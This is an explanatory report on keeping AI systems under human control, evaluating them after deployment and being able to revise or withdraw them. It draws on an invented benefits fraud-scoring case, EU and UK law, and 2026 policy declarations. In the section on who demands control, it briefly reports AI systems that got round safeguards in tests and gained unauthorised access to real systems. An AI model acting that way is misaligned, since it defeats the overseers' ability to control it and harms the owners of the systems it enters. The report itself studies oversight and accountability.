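# Human control, periodic evaluation and revisability of AI systems

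## What controlling, evaluating and revising an AI system mean

Governments and companies use AI systems to rank job applicants, score borrowers and flag benefit claims for review. Many laws, declarations and codes of ethics make three demands of the people who build and run such systems. Humans must keep control of the systems. Someone must evaluate them again after they go into use, because a test before launch covers only the conditions at that time. It must also be possible to change the systems or withdraw them, which means ending their use or supply. The same demands now extend to general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots and coding assistants. One company trains such a model, and many others build it into their own products.

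Human control is the ability of people or institutions to set an AI system's purpose, intervene in its operation and stop it. Periodic evaluation means assessing a deployed system against predetermined criteria, at set intervals or after set events. Revisability is, roughly, the ability in practice of a body with authority to change, suspend or withdraw the system in time and at a bearable cost. An organisation can meet one of these demands and fail the others. For example, an office where an official approves every automated decision may not know whether the system has got worse since last year. Another office may evaluate its system every quarter but have no right under its contract to change it.

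### A city that scores benefit claims

An invented case helps to distinguish the terms. A city that pays housing and income support buys a model from a software company. The model scores each new claim for likely fraud, using the claim form and patterns in past claims. Claims that score below a threshold go straight to payment. Claims that score above it go to a caseworker, who can ask for more documents, hold the payment or refuse the claim.

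Each month, investigators establish whether 500 of the claims were fraudulent. The city can compare scores with actual outcomes only for these 500, because it doesn't know whether the other claims were fraudulent. Only 50 of the 500 come from members of a minority group, which limits how soon anyone could notice that the scores had begun to disadvantage the group.

European law calls the software company the provider, because it develops the system and puts it on the market, and the city the deployer, because it uses the system on or for other people. A city that wrote its own model would be both. The claimants are neither, though the errors mostly affect them. The provider and the deployer know different things and have different powers. The company can retrain the model, but it never meets a claimant. The city hears the complaints and can stop using the scores, but it may be unable to find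 out why a particular claim scored high.

### Three levels at which people can act

People can act on a single decision, on the system, or on the institution's choice to rely on a system of this kind.

Most of what people call human oversight happens at the level of the single decision. For example, a caseworker opens a flagged claim, sees that the declared income conflicts with the tax record, phones the claimant, learns that the employer filed late, and releases the money. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, defines oversight at this level. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) says that at least one human operator monitors the system's operation, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. The document concentrates on real-time oversight, when an operator can still step in before an output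 takes effect. One of its examples, which resembles the invented city, is an automated welfare system that should alert a human operator when income records contradict the declared income, or when a claimant's hardship is undocumented.

At the level of the system, someone can raise the threshold, remove an input such as the postcode, retrain the model, suspend it, or restore an earlier version after a faulty update (a rollback). Each of these changes affects every later claim. Making them also requires information that a caseworker does not have. Suppose the system flags honest claimants from the minority group twice as often as other honest claimants. The pattern appears only when somebody compares several hundred files, so even a careful and fair caseworker who handles them one by one could miss it.

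The institutional level concerns whether the city should score claims for fraud at all, on what evidence, and for how long. The city council, a court, or a national regulator might decide this. Control by such a body is called institutional oversight. The body can choose options that improving the model can't provide, such as checking a random sample of claims, hiring more caseworkers, or accepting some fraud to pay people quickly.

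Power at one level does not include power at another. For example, a caseworker can override thirty scores in a month without changing the model, and a council can vote to end the scoring without reopening claims that caseworkers have already refused.

The terms "human in the loop", "human on the loop" and "human in command" correspond roughly to the levels. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) takes them from the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines. A human in the loop takes an active part in the decision process and corrects outputs as they come, which is control at the level of the single decision. A human on the loop supervises a system that runs by itself, and steps in when something looks wrong. This fits the system level best, provided the supervisor can do more than correct individual cases. A human in command holds final authority over the system's objectives, which is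 institutional control.

People use these phrases loosely. To illustrate command, Kandikatla and Radeljić describe a researcher who reviews an AI system's predictions of safety risks in a clinical trial and then approves, modifies or rejects its recommendations. This is hard to distinguish from being in the loop. In their example of a human on the loop, software processes reports of non-serious side effects and passes the difficult ones to a person, who again works on individual cases. Asking whether the person can change this claim, the model, or the city's reliance on it is more reliable than going by the label.

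The two authors also make their own proposal to match the phrases to degrees of risk, with a human in the loop for high and medium risk and a human on the loop for low risk. This makes sense as a way to ration expensive staff time. But it would mislead if treated as a choice between alternatives, because a system that can stop someone's rent money needs people at all three levels, and a diligent caseworker can't make up for a council that doesn't understand the system it bought.

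### Who answers to whom

Accountability differs from control in that it concerns what people owe one another for having used a system, rather than what they can do to the system. Most writers on algorithms start from an account of accountability that Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, published in 2007. He describes it as a relation between an actor and a forum, which is the body or public to which the actor owes an explanation. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) sets out the parts of this relation: the forum can request information about what the actor did, the two can discuss it, and the forum can impose a sanction. Kun holds that there is no accountability without a sanction.

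In the city, the benefits department is the actor and the elected council is the forum. The council asks how many claims the model flagged last year, how many of those turned out to be fraudulent, and how the figures differ for the minority group. The head of the department appears before a committee, explains the choice of threshold, and has to answer follow-up questions. If the answers are poor, the council can cut the budget, replace the head or order the department to stop. Accountability is weaker if any of these elements is missing. For example, a department that publishes its figures on a website, where nobody has standing to question them, is transparent but not accountable.

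Several such relations can exist at once. When a claimant appeals, a court becomes the forum for that one decision. A regulator can be the forum for the software company. The council questions the department and in turn answers to the voters. Kun's examples vary in the same way, from a manager who reviews the work of AI developers to campaign groups that commission audits and publicise the results. The software company answers to the city under a contract, but it may owe the claimants no explanation.

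Kun sometimes writes as if the AI itself were the actor, and complains that people cannot question or sanction it. In this report, the actor is always a person or an organisation. A fraud model has no budget or reputation to lose, so sanctioning it would do nothing. Some philosophers worry that this leaves a responsibility gap, meaning harms for which no person seems fairly answerable.

The most useful part of Kun's account for this subject is its last step, updating the AI system. He describes accountability as a chain that starts with the delegation of a task, continues through the request for an explanation, the response, the debate, the judgment and the sanction, and ends with this update. A forum that finds its judgment incomplete can return to the debate or ask for more data. An update can also follow directly from a question or discussion, before any sanction. Kun concedes that discussions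 of accountability usually omit the update and that it could sometimes count as a sanction. He keeps it separate because he thinks the purpose of accountability is better future conduct, and that reward and punishment are only tools for achieving it.

The example supports this separation. If the council reprimands the head of the benefits department but the model keeps scoring claims exactly as before, the actor has suffered a consequence and every element of Bovens's relation is present, yet nothing has changed for the people who claim benefits. Whether something can change depends on the contract, the budget, the staff and the software. What the ability to revise or withdraw a system adds to accountability therefore cannot be determined from the definition alone.

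Scholars disagree about where accountability ends. Kun cites Lindberg (2013), who takes a narrower view and counts only the sanction for failing to answer the forum properly as part of accountability. On that view, an order to change the model falls outside it. Bovens leans towards a broader view. In a passage Kun quotes, he observes that officials who expect a bad verdict will often adjust their policies before it comes. But this works only if they can adjust them. A department locked into a model it cannot alter may foresee the council's anger and be unable to do anything about it.

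### Changing a system and undoing what it did

A system that worked at launch can stop working even if no one changes it. Drift is a change in a system's performance after deployment. The data can change, for example, if the city redesigns its claim form and applicants start to enter weekly income in a field that used to hold monthly income. The population can change, as when a factory closes and several hundred people who have never claimed before apply in one month. The use can change if busy caseworkers begin to treat a high score as proof when it was meant as a reason to check the claim. The system itself can change when the company ships an update. Evaluation after deployment also has to be able to catch faults that are not drift, such as a model that was unfair to the minority group from its first day.

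Suppose the city finds such a fault in June, in an update that the company installed in March, and restores the earlier version the same afternoon. The earlier version scores new claims from then on, but the claimants whose money stopped in March are still three months short. The city can pay them the arrears, perhaps with interest, but it cannot give back a flat to a family whose landlord evicted them in May.

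Changing a system is different from undoing its effects on the world, and the word reversibility is best kept for the second. Either can be easy while the other is hard. The city could switch off its fraud model in an afternoon and still face harms that no one can repair. A company might run its payroll on software so entangled with everything else that replacing it would take years, yet be able to correct any wrong payslip in five minutes. Fast revision matters more when effects are hard to undo, because each week of delay adds people whom no later correction will fully help. Repair also depends on records. The city can compensate only the claimants it can identify, and to identify them it has to know which version of the model scored which claim.

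### The example under the EU AI Act

Much of this discussion refers to the EU AI Act, in force since August 2024. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, lists the four levels of risk into which the law sorts AI systems: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or no risk. The unacceptable level covers nine banned practices, such as social scoring. A separate chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that a system can count as high-risk in two ways. Either it is a product, or the safety component of a product, that falls under the EU legislation listed in Annex I and needs a third-party assessment, or its use is listed in Annex III. The main duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 and August 2027. The European Union's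 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I, on the ground that technical standards and national authorities were late. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed and do not depend on when the standards are ready. The dates were unchanged on 3 December 2026, according to the law firm William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026).

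The invented city's system falls under Annex III of the EU AI Act. The European Commission's guidance page *Essential Services* gives the example of a system that flags applications for benefits such as sickness pay when it detects signs of fraud. A human case handler then decides whether the claim is fraudulent. The Commission still classifies the system as high-risk because the flag determines who faces further scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal. Having a person make each decision therefore does not exempt the system from the law. A tool that only summarises medical reports for a case handler, who must still review the relevant information before deciding, is not classified as high-risk.

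Each of the three demands has some counterpart in the Act. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Providers must have a plan for monitoring their systems once they are on the market. Authorities can have a system withdrawn or recalled.

The transitional rule is less favourable to revision. If the city puts its model into service before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties apply only once the design changes significantly or, because the city is a public authority, by 2 August 2030 at the latest. A private lender with an old credit-scoring model has no such deadline. The rule spares owners of existing systems from having to certify them all at once, and the European Union presents it as a way to give providers enough time and clear rules. But for some years, an organisation that leaves an old system alone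 will have fewer duties than one that redesigns it. The strength of this incentive to avoid redesign will depend on which repairs regulators count as a significant change.

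## Why people should keep control of AI systems

The argument that people give most often for human control is about responsibility. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. When a decision can seriously affect someone's life, somebody must be answerable for it.
2. Present AI systems cannot be answerable for anything.
3. People are fairly answerable only for what they can understand and change.
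4. So people must keep enough understanding of AI systems, and enough power over them, to answer for what the systems do.

A person is answerable if others can fairly ask them for reasons, blame them if the reasons are bad, and expect them to put things right. Suppose a claimant in the invented city loses her rent support and asks who decided this, but nobody tells her. The caseworker says the score was high, the software company says it only supplied the model, and the head of the benefits department says nobody could have predicted the score.

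All three premises have serious opponents. Even if they hold, the conclusion does not require a person to approve every decision. A department head who knows how often the scores are wrong, and who can stop using them, could answer for an automatic decision that no caseworker saw.

### Whether accuracy matters more than having someone to blame

On one view, accuracy should come first. Someone harmed by a bad decision would usually prefer that it had never happened. If a machine makes fewer mistakes than an official, insisting on the official means harming some people so that others have somebody to blame.

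The best-known evidence for this view concerns bail. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant goes home or waits in jail for trial, based largely on a prediction of what the defendant would do if free. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm on records of about 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They estimated that following its predictions could cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. They counted mainly failure to appear in court as crime, because New York law told judges to consider the risk of flight. People who rank answerability above accuracy should justify that choice to the defendants who would be jailed needlessly as a result.

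These figures come from a simulation. No judge used the algorithm, and real judges can ignore a recommendation. Nobody can know, either, whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court. The researchers partly worked around this problem by using the fact that New York judges differ in leniency and were assigned cases more or less at random. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released and let the algorithm pick which of them to jail until it matched the jailing rate of stricter judges. The algorithm did better than the strict judges. But the headline estimates also assume that jailed defendants would have behaved much like released defendants with similar records. A judge may have seen something in the courtroom that the records leave out, and more powerful software would not solve that problem.

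Even if the estimates are right, they describe a range of possible policies, from much less crime at one end to far fewer people in jail at the other, and no amount of data can settle which to choose. Someone has to decide how many missed court dates must be prevented to justify jailing one person for a month. The city faces the same kind of choice when it sets the threshold for its fraud scores, since a lower threshold catches more fraud but delays more honest claimants. Somebody should be accountable for these choices, however accurate the model is.

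Accuracy also leaves out some of what people want from a decision. In his encyclical, or papal teaching letter, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), Pope Leo XIV objects to fully delegating decisions about jobs, credit and public services to systems that have neither mercy nor hope that people can change. One need not share his theology to see the point. A prediction from past records is based on how people similar to a defendant behaved, but a defendant who has stopped drinking wants the judge to consider that change.

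These replies support the demand that someone be answerable for the system, but they give much weaker support to the idea that a person should decide each case. If an algorithm predicts better than the officials who use it, an answerable department head might do best to stop those officials from overriding it. How often human reviewers improve on a machine's decisions is an empirical question.

### Whether an AI system could answer for itself

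Some proposals would hold the AI system itself partly accountable for the harm it causes. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), separated accountability from responsibility. On their account, an artificial agent that causes harm can be accountable for it without having intentions or feelings, and the fitting response is to modify, disconnect or delete the agent. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", who would be liable for the damage they caused. The Commission never proposed such a status.

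Punishing an AI system differs from fining a company, though supporters can point out that companies also have no body or conscience and that most people find fining them sensible. When a court fines a company, shareholders lose money, managers fear for their jobs, and some of them change how the company works. A fraud model has nobody inside it to respond this way. Money set aside to pay its fines would in effect be an insurance fund, which could even protect the people who built the model if claimants could sue only the fund. Deleting the model might be a good idea as a repair, but it would not punish anyone.

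Leo XIV rejects the idea of artificial moral agents. He writes that AI systems have no moral conscience and do not bear responsibility for consequences, and that moral judgement requires conscience and recognising the other as a person. The responsibility argument does not depend on so broad a claim. Someone who thinks a future machine might have a conscience can still agree that the city's model has nothing to lose and cannot promise to do better.

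Responsibility is less obvious with newer systems than with a fraud score, because a chatbot can give a fluent reason for what it did and apologize. But it cannot commit the department to anything, and the company may replace it next month. Even if some later system could answer for its conduct, the people who chose to use it would still have to answer for it too, just as managers answer for employees who are themselves answerable for their work.

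### What people can fairly answer for

Most of the philosophical work concerns the claim that people are fairly answerable only for what they can understand and change. Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). Usually, the maker is to blame if a machine fails when used properly, and the operator is to blame if they misuse it. Matthias argued that these rules don't work for machines that learn, because their behaviour depends on what they encounter after leaving the factory, so neither the maker nor the operator can predict it. If control is a condition of fair blame, then nobody is fairly to blame for some of the harms these machines cause. He thought that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

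Leo XIV observes that developers "cultivate" current systems more than they build them, and that much about the systems' internal processes remains unknown. Developers can therefore fail to predict a model's behaviour even if it does not change after deployment.

Lawyers could reply that people may not need control of an AI system to be answerable for it, because strict liability can make them pay for harms they did not cause through any fault and could not foresee. Someone who keeps a tiger, for example, pays for the injuries it causes, however carefully they built the cage. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive applies a similar rule to defective software, including AI, for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

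Strict liability gives the claimant only limited help. The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not a purely financial loss such as an unpaid benefit. Even when claimants receive compensation, they may not receive an explanation. Strict liability also seems fair to the owner of a tiger largely because the owner chose to keep one. It would seem much less fair to make a caseworker pay when her manager ordered her to use the scores. The legal practice is therefore still compatible with a weaker version of the premise, that people can be held responsible for a particular error they couldn't have foreseen only if they had a real choice about running the risk. That version applies less to the caseworker than to whoever decided to buy the system and could decide to stop using it.

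In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that the gap exists. He argues that writers who see one understand responsibility too narrowly. To hold someone responsible can mean judging the character their conduct shows, asking for their reasons, or demanding that they make amends. When one of these makes no sense, another still may. The head of the benefits department could not have foreseen the mistake in March, so it would be odd to call her cruel, but the claimant can still ask her why she trusted the model and expect her to pay the arrears.

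Tigard is right that there is nearly always someone to hold responsible, but it may not be the right person. An organisation under pressure can usually find someone named in its records, often a junior employee with little influence over the system. Tigard also assumes that the person who takes responsibility can do something about the problem. If he is correct, the case for control rests on the more modest claim that holding people responsible is fairer, and more useful to others, when they have some control, rather than on the danger that nobody will be responsible.

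Rules that accept proof of control as a defence can fail the people an AI system harms. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) suggests that people who can prove they met reasonable duties of control at the critical stages have a clear framework for settling who is accountable. That helps someone who is unfairly accused. But everyone in the city could meet their duties and the claimant could still lose her flat. Each of them could then use proof of control as a defence, and she would be no better off.

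### Tracking and tracing

"Meaningful human control" is the usual name for enough control over a system for people to be responsible for what it does. Liu and Xu trace the phrase to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36, and say it became a central theme of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in 2014. The phrase still has no agreed definition, and the United States has criticised it as subjective and vague.

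Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered the most influential definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from work by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza on when people are responsible for their own actions. As Liu and Xu summarise it, the process that leads to the action must respond to reasons for and against it, and it must be the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned these into two conditions for a system that includes both machines and people:

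- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in the design or use of the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may justly hold them responsible for those effects.

A system can run automatically and still meet both conditions, and it can fail both even if a person approves every output.

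In the benefits example, the council wants to stop fraud and to pay honest people quickly. The system tracks those aims only if its results depend on the facts that matter to them and not on other facts. The claimant with the mismatched income records was honest, and her employer had filed late. If the caseworker has time to phone her, the model and the caseworker together respond to her honesty. If the caseworker has four minutes per file and refuses every claim above a certain score, an honest claimant and a fraudulent one with the same paperwork get the same result. The system also fails to track the council's aims if it flags honest members of the minority group twice as often as other honest claimants.

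Tracing can fail even when several competent people are involved. The company's data scientist understands the model but sees herself as a supplier, with no duties to the claimants. The caseworker accepts that claimants may blame him but has never seen an error rate. The head of department signed the contract on the company's assurances and doesn't know how the model affects late filers. Between them they understand the system and accept responsibility for it, but no one person does both. The city could fix this fairly cheaply by putting a named official in charge of the system, showing her the monthly errors for each group, and giving her the authority to suspend the scoring. Without the figures and the authority, her appointment would only make the city look compliant.

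The account is weak, though, on whose reasons a system should track. The company wants to renew its contract, the council wants to save money, and the claimants want money for food. Suppose the council quietly hopes that delays will discourage people from claiming. A model that delays honest claims would serve that aim, even with a responsible official in charge who understands what she is doing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can answer that a wish to deter honest claimants is not a relevant moral reason. But somebody then has to decide which reasons are relevant, and their two conditions do not specify who should do so.

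### Democratic authority

Another argument is that people who live under public power must be able to change how it is used, through elections, representatives and courts. Scoring benefit claims is a use of public power because it helps determine who gets their rent paid on time. So the city's residents must be able, through their council, to change the scoring or end it.

This argument holds even if nobody is at fault and the model is accurate. If a company supplied a flawless fraud detector but chose the threshold itself and refused to discuss it, the residents would still have a complaint, because people they never elected would have taken over a choice about how to treat them.

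Leo XIV makes a related argument from subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that larger institutions should not take over what smaller communities can do for themselves. He writes that communities must keep the ability to make choices and corrections, and that overseeing a system is not enough if others have already set its standards. This also makes him wary of "alignment", the attempt to give AI systems human values, because he thinks a more moral AI is not enough if a few people determine the morality.

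Democracies keep some officials, such as judges and central bankers, out of voters' direct control, but a parliament can rewrite a central bank's mandate, and judges publish their reasons. One could argue that a well-designed scoring system deserves the same protection from political meddling. Such independence is compatible with indirect control as long as the council can still change the rules.

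A harder objection is that a majority may use its control badly. Voters might favor a model that treats an unpopular minority harshly. Democratic control therefore needs limits that protect individuals, such as laws against discrimination and a right of appeal, which the argument from democratic authority does not supply. The argument also applies less easily to private firms such as banks, whose customers don't elect their boards. Extending it to credit scoring requires the further claim that people cannot easily escape the power a bank holds over them. Leo XIV thinks large technology companies hold such power because they set the conditions on which others take part in digital life.

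### Mistakes in design

The other independent argument starts from human error. People who design a system can misjudge its purpose, its data or the place where it will run. Testing finds only some of these mistakes, so somebody has to be able to correct the system after it goes into use. For example, everyone might have missed the mix-up over weekly and monthly income on the city's new form, and it would still need fixing urgently, whoever was to blame.

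This way of thinking is older than the current models. *Maintaining Control Over AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2021) describes how the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman contrasted "AI rationalism" with "AI empiricism", by which he meant gathering evidence and constantly assessing systems.

People who intervene in AI systems also make mistakes. An engineer who hurriedly changes a threshold can do more damage than the original fault, and an intruder or a corrupt official could misuse a mechanism for stopping a system. The fact that AI systems make errors is therefore a reason to let people correct them if each change is tested before it goes live, the person who made it is recorded, and the old version is kept ready, but it is little reason to let anyone override anything.

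### Who demands human control now

Each of these arguments has prominent supporters in 2026, and they want different things from control.

In *Magnifica Humanitas*, dated 15 May, Leo XIV bases his case for human control mostly on responsibility. He wants it clearly defined at every stage, from the people who design a system to those who rely on it for a decision. He defines accountability as being able to identify who must justify a decision, monitor it, and where necessary challenge it and remedy the harm. He admits that the systems' opacity makes this harder.

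His strictest rule, in a passage on war, is that it is "not permissible to entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems". He asks for a chain of responsibility that others can identify and verify, enough time to make a moral judgement, and records that let people reconstruct how a decision was made. The words "otherwise irreversible" cover more than killing, but he does not explain what they would mean in civilian life. If the rule covers any decision whose consequences nobody can undo, such as a refused benefit claim that ends in an eviction, it applies to many civilian offices.

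In March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published the *Pro-Human AI Declaration*. Its list of principles begins by asserting that humanity must remain in control and that humans should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". According to the institute's *Statement of Shared Principles on AI*, a coalition drafted the 33 principles at workshops and met in New Orleans to ratify them. The institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, justified them by citing harm to children, job losses, and the concentration of power in a few billionaires and their machines. According to i-SCOOP's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, the signatories include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the economist Daron Acemoglu and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, and the declaration requires that operators be able to shut down powerful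 systems promptly.

The campaigners argue that the public agrees with them. A poll on the website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* found that American voters preferred human control to fast development by eight to one, with 73 per cent of Trump voters and 89 per cent of Harris voters choosing control. But the alternative was fast and lightly regulated development, so respondents who wanted both speed and control had no obvious way to say so. The poll is better evidence that people dislike the idea of losing control than of what they would give up to keep it.

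On 21 September, the President of the Republic of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which concerns the most capable general-purpose models. The initial signatories, who were leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission, declared that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They gave safety and security as their grounds, citing AI systems that had recently got round the safeguards in tests and gained unauthorised access to real systems.

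The signatories ask companies for safety protocols, mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. They ask governments for common standards and shared reports of serious incidents, and they ask UN members to explore a new international institution. None of these requests would by itself give anyone the power to withdraw a model already in use, which is surprising because control is in the call's title. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the call is not binding, and the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories.

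Nine more countries signed soon afterwards, according to *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation* in The Independent Singapore. After a follow-up meeting in October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a trial scheme for sharing reports of failures and near misses, as airlines do.

A declaration from Paris on 9 November deals more directly with control of deployed systems. The companies that signed it, including OpenAI and Anthropic, committed to shutting down their systems when things go wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. They already had the power to do this, and for now have only promised to use it. France and five other countries joined this time, but the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not. The French presidency's announcement gave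 no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

Not everyone accepts the security argument. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reported that about 400 scientists called in October for an international body to oversee how developers contain AI systems with advanced hacking abilities. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with two of the signatories, did not sign. He has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not a threat to human existence. He may well be right, and his view weakens the case for treating the incidents as signs of catastrophe. But people have just as much reason to keep the ability to correct AI systems, because the argument from mistakes in design is about engineering failures.

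The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign statement from September 2025, cites expert warnings that meaningful human control will become increasingly difficult in the coming years. If the experts are right, it makes sense to build the means of control before they are needed. But the prediction is uncertain, and some precautions are expensive.

### What control costs

People who think these demands slow down useful systems have a reasonable case. Suppose the city's benefits office receives 20,000 claims a month, and the city requires a caseworker to spend ten minutes on every one, including those that now go straight to payment. That takes about 3,300 hours a month, the full working time of roughly 21 people. If the city can't hire them, honest claimants wait longer for their rent money. They are unlikely to blame the rule for the delay, so the harm from too much control is easier to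 overlook than the harm from too little.

The same holds for systems that nobody has deployed yet. When the British government joined the Paris discussions, it stressed that AI might improve the treatment of cancer and dementia. A patient who would have benefited from a treatment that was delayed will probably never know. If the bail estimates were even half right, years of caution about such algorithms would also have harmed people in jail.

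Leo XIV calls for rigorous evaluation and "at times, a slower pace" in adopting AI, because laws and institutions develop more slowly than the technology. This argument is persuasive where institutions use the extra time to catch up, for example by writing laws and training inspectors. Otherwise, the delay only postpones the benefits of AI.

The burden of human control depends heavily on its form. Approving every decision takes staff time every day. Giving a named official good figures and the authority to suspend a system costs perhaps one salary. Testing before deployment delays the launch, but most of the expense is one-time. The October letter asked developers to keep frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first, which would rule out much of the work that companies want the models to do. People who object to human control usually have the more burdensome forms in mind,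 but the responsibility argument supports the lighter ones at least as well.

Some people also object to new rules in general. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, told Reuters in October that the AI Act is sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. Donald Trump has rejected stricter regulation, arguing that the United States must keep its lead over China, according to Refresher's *Svetoví lídri varujú pred nekontrolovaným vývojom AI*. If one country holds back and its rival doesn't, the rival may end up with the more powerful systems and the world may be no safer. This is a serious argument about training frontier models, and a reason to seek rules that bind both countries. It hardly applies to a benefits office, which has no foreign competitor and can take another month to find out whether its model works.

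## What human overseers can and cannot do

In the invented benefits office, human control mostly consists of a caseworker with a flagged claim, a score and a few minutes to decide. European and British law rely heavily on people in this position. Researchers have tested how well such people do, with discouraging results for most kinds of decision, but the exceptions matter for how an office should use its staff.

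### What the law requires of an overseer

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is mainly a rule about design. Providers must build high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). Among other things, the system must enable overseers to understand its capacities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, and stay aware of the human tendency to rely on it too much (European Commission, *Article 14*). Overseers must also be able to disregard an output or stop the system, according to myctrl.tools' *Human Oversight*. Deployers have a separate duty under Article 26(2) to appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, according to Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*.

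The strictest rule covers systems that identify people from biometric data such as faces. Two competent people must each confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, whereas one overseer is enough for a fraud score. *EU AI Act human oversight* notes exceptions to the two-person rule for some police, border and asylum uses.

An older rule applies to automated decisions in general. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. The word "solely" appears to let any firm avoid the rule simply by having an employee sign off on the computer's output.

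*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a ruling by the EU's highest court (the CJEU) that lawyers usually call the SCHUFA judgment, made this harder. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked the company what data it held about her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

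The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The CJEU reasoned that when a bank relies so strongly on a score, producing the score is already an automated decision. Otherwise nobody would owe the applicant an explanation of the score. SCHUFA would be exempt because it had decided nothing, and the bank generally would not know how the score worked.

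If the city's caseworkers refuse 97 of every 100 claims that score above the threshold, the score could count as the decision under the reasoning in SCHUFA, even though a person signed every refusal. But the SCHUFA result depends on a factual finding about what banks did with the scores (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The judgment doesn't set a percentage, and the outcome would be much less certain for an office whose caseworkers clear a third of the flagged claims.

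Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since loosened it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, describes the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*). Under *Automated individual decision-making*, the new section of the UK GDPR, a decision is solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in it.

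For human involvement to be meaningful under the ICO's draft *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (March 2026), the reviewer should look at the case while the outcome can still change, have the power and discretion to change it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant data into account. These criteria apply to every decision, so spot checks are not sufficient. Letting a claimant ask for a human review afterwards does not count either, because the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* treats this as a separate safeguard for automated decisions. The city sends low-scoring claims straight to payment, so in Britain these payments would be solely automated decisions. According to Mondaq's *UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code Of Practice*, a statutory code that courts must take into account will probably not take effect until 2027.

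These rules differ in their details, but all of them imply that an overseer who is more than a rubber stamp needs roughly the same things:

- authority to change or reject the result
- competence, including knowledge of where the system tends to fail
- information about the case beyond the score
- time to use all of this before the decision takes effect

The rules are vaguest about how long a review should take. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on automated decisions in Britain, says that human review should be timely, and the ICO specifies when it must happen, but neither sets a minimum length. An office could therefore give well-trained caseworkers full authority but only four minutes per file.

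The ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about recruitment software and found that they often relied on it without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*.

### Automation bias

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that human oversight mostly fails even where organisations follow the rules. He collected 41 laws, guidance documents and other policy texts on human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 require that officials keep their discretion, and seven require that human involvement be meaningful. He found that policymakers rarely cited evidence that oversight achieves what they intend.

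His first criticism is that people are bad at oversight. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system and so examine the evidence less carefully. A caseworker makes an error of omission if she overlooks a forged payslip because the software raised no alarm. She makes an error of commission if she refuses a claim because the score is high, although the tax record in front of her shows that the claimant is honest.

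Psychologists first studied this in aviation. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Students with an automated aid stopped looking at the instruments because the aid was usually right. They missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to report, compared with 3 per cent of the same events for students without an aid.

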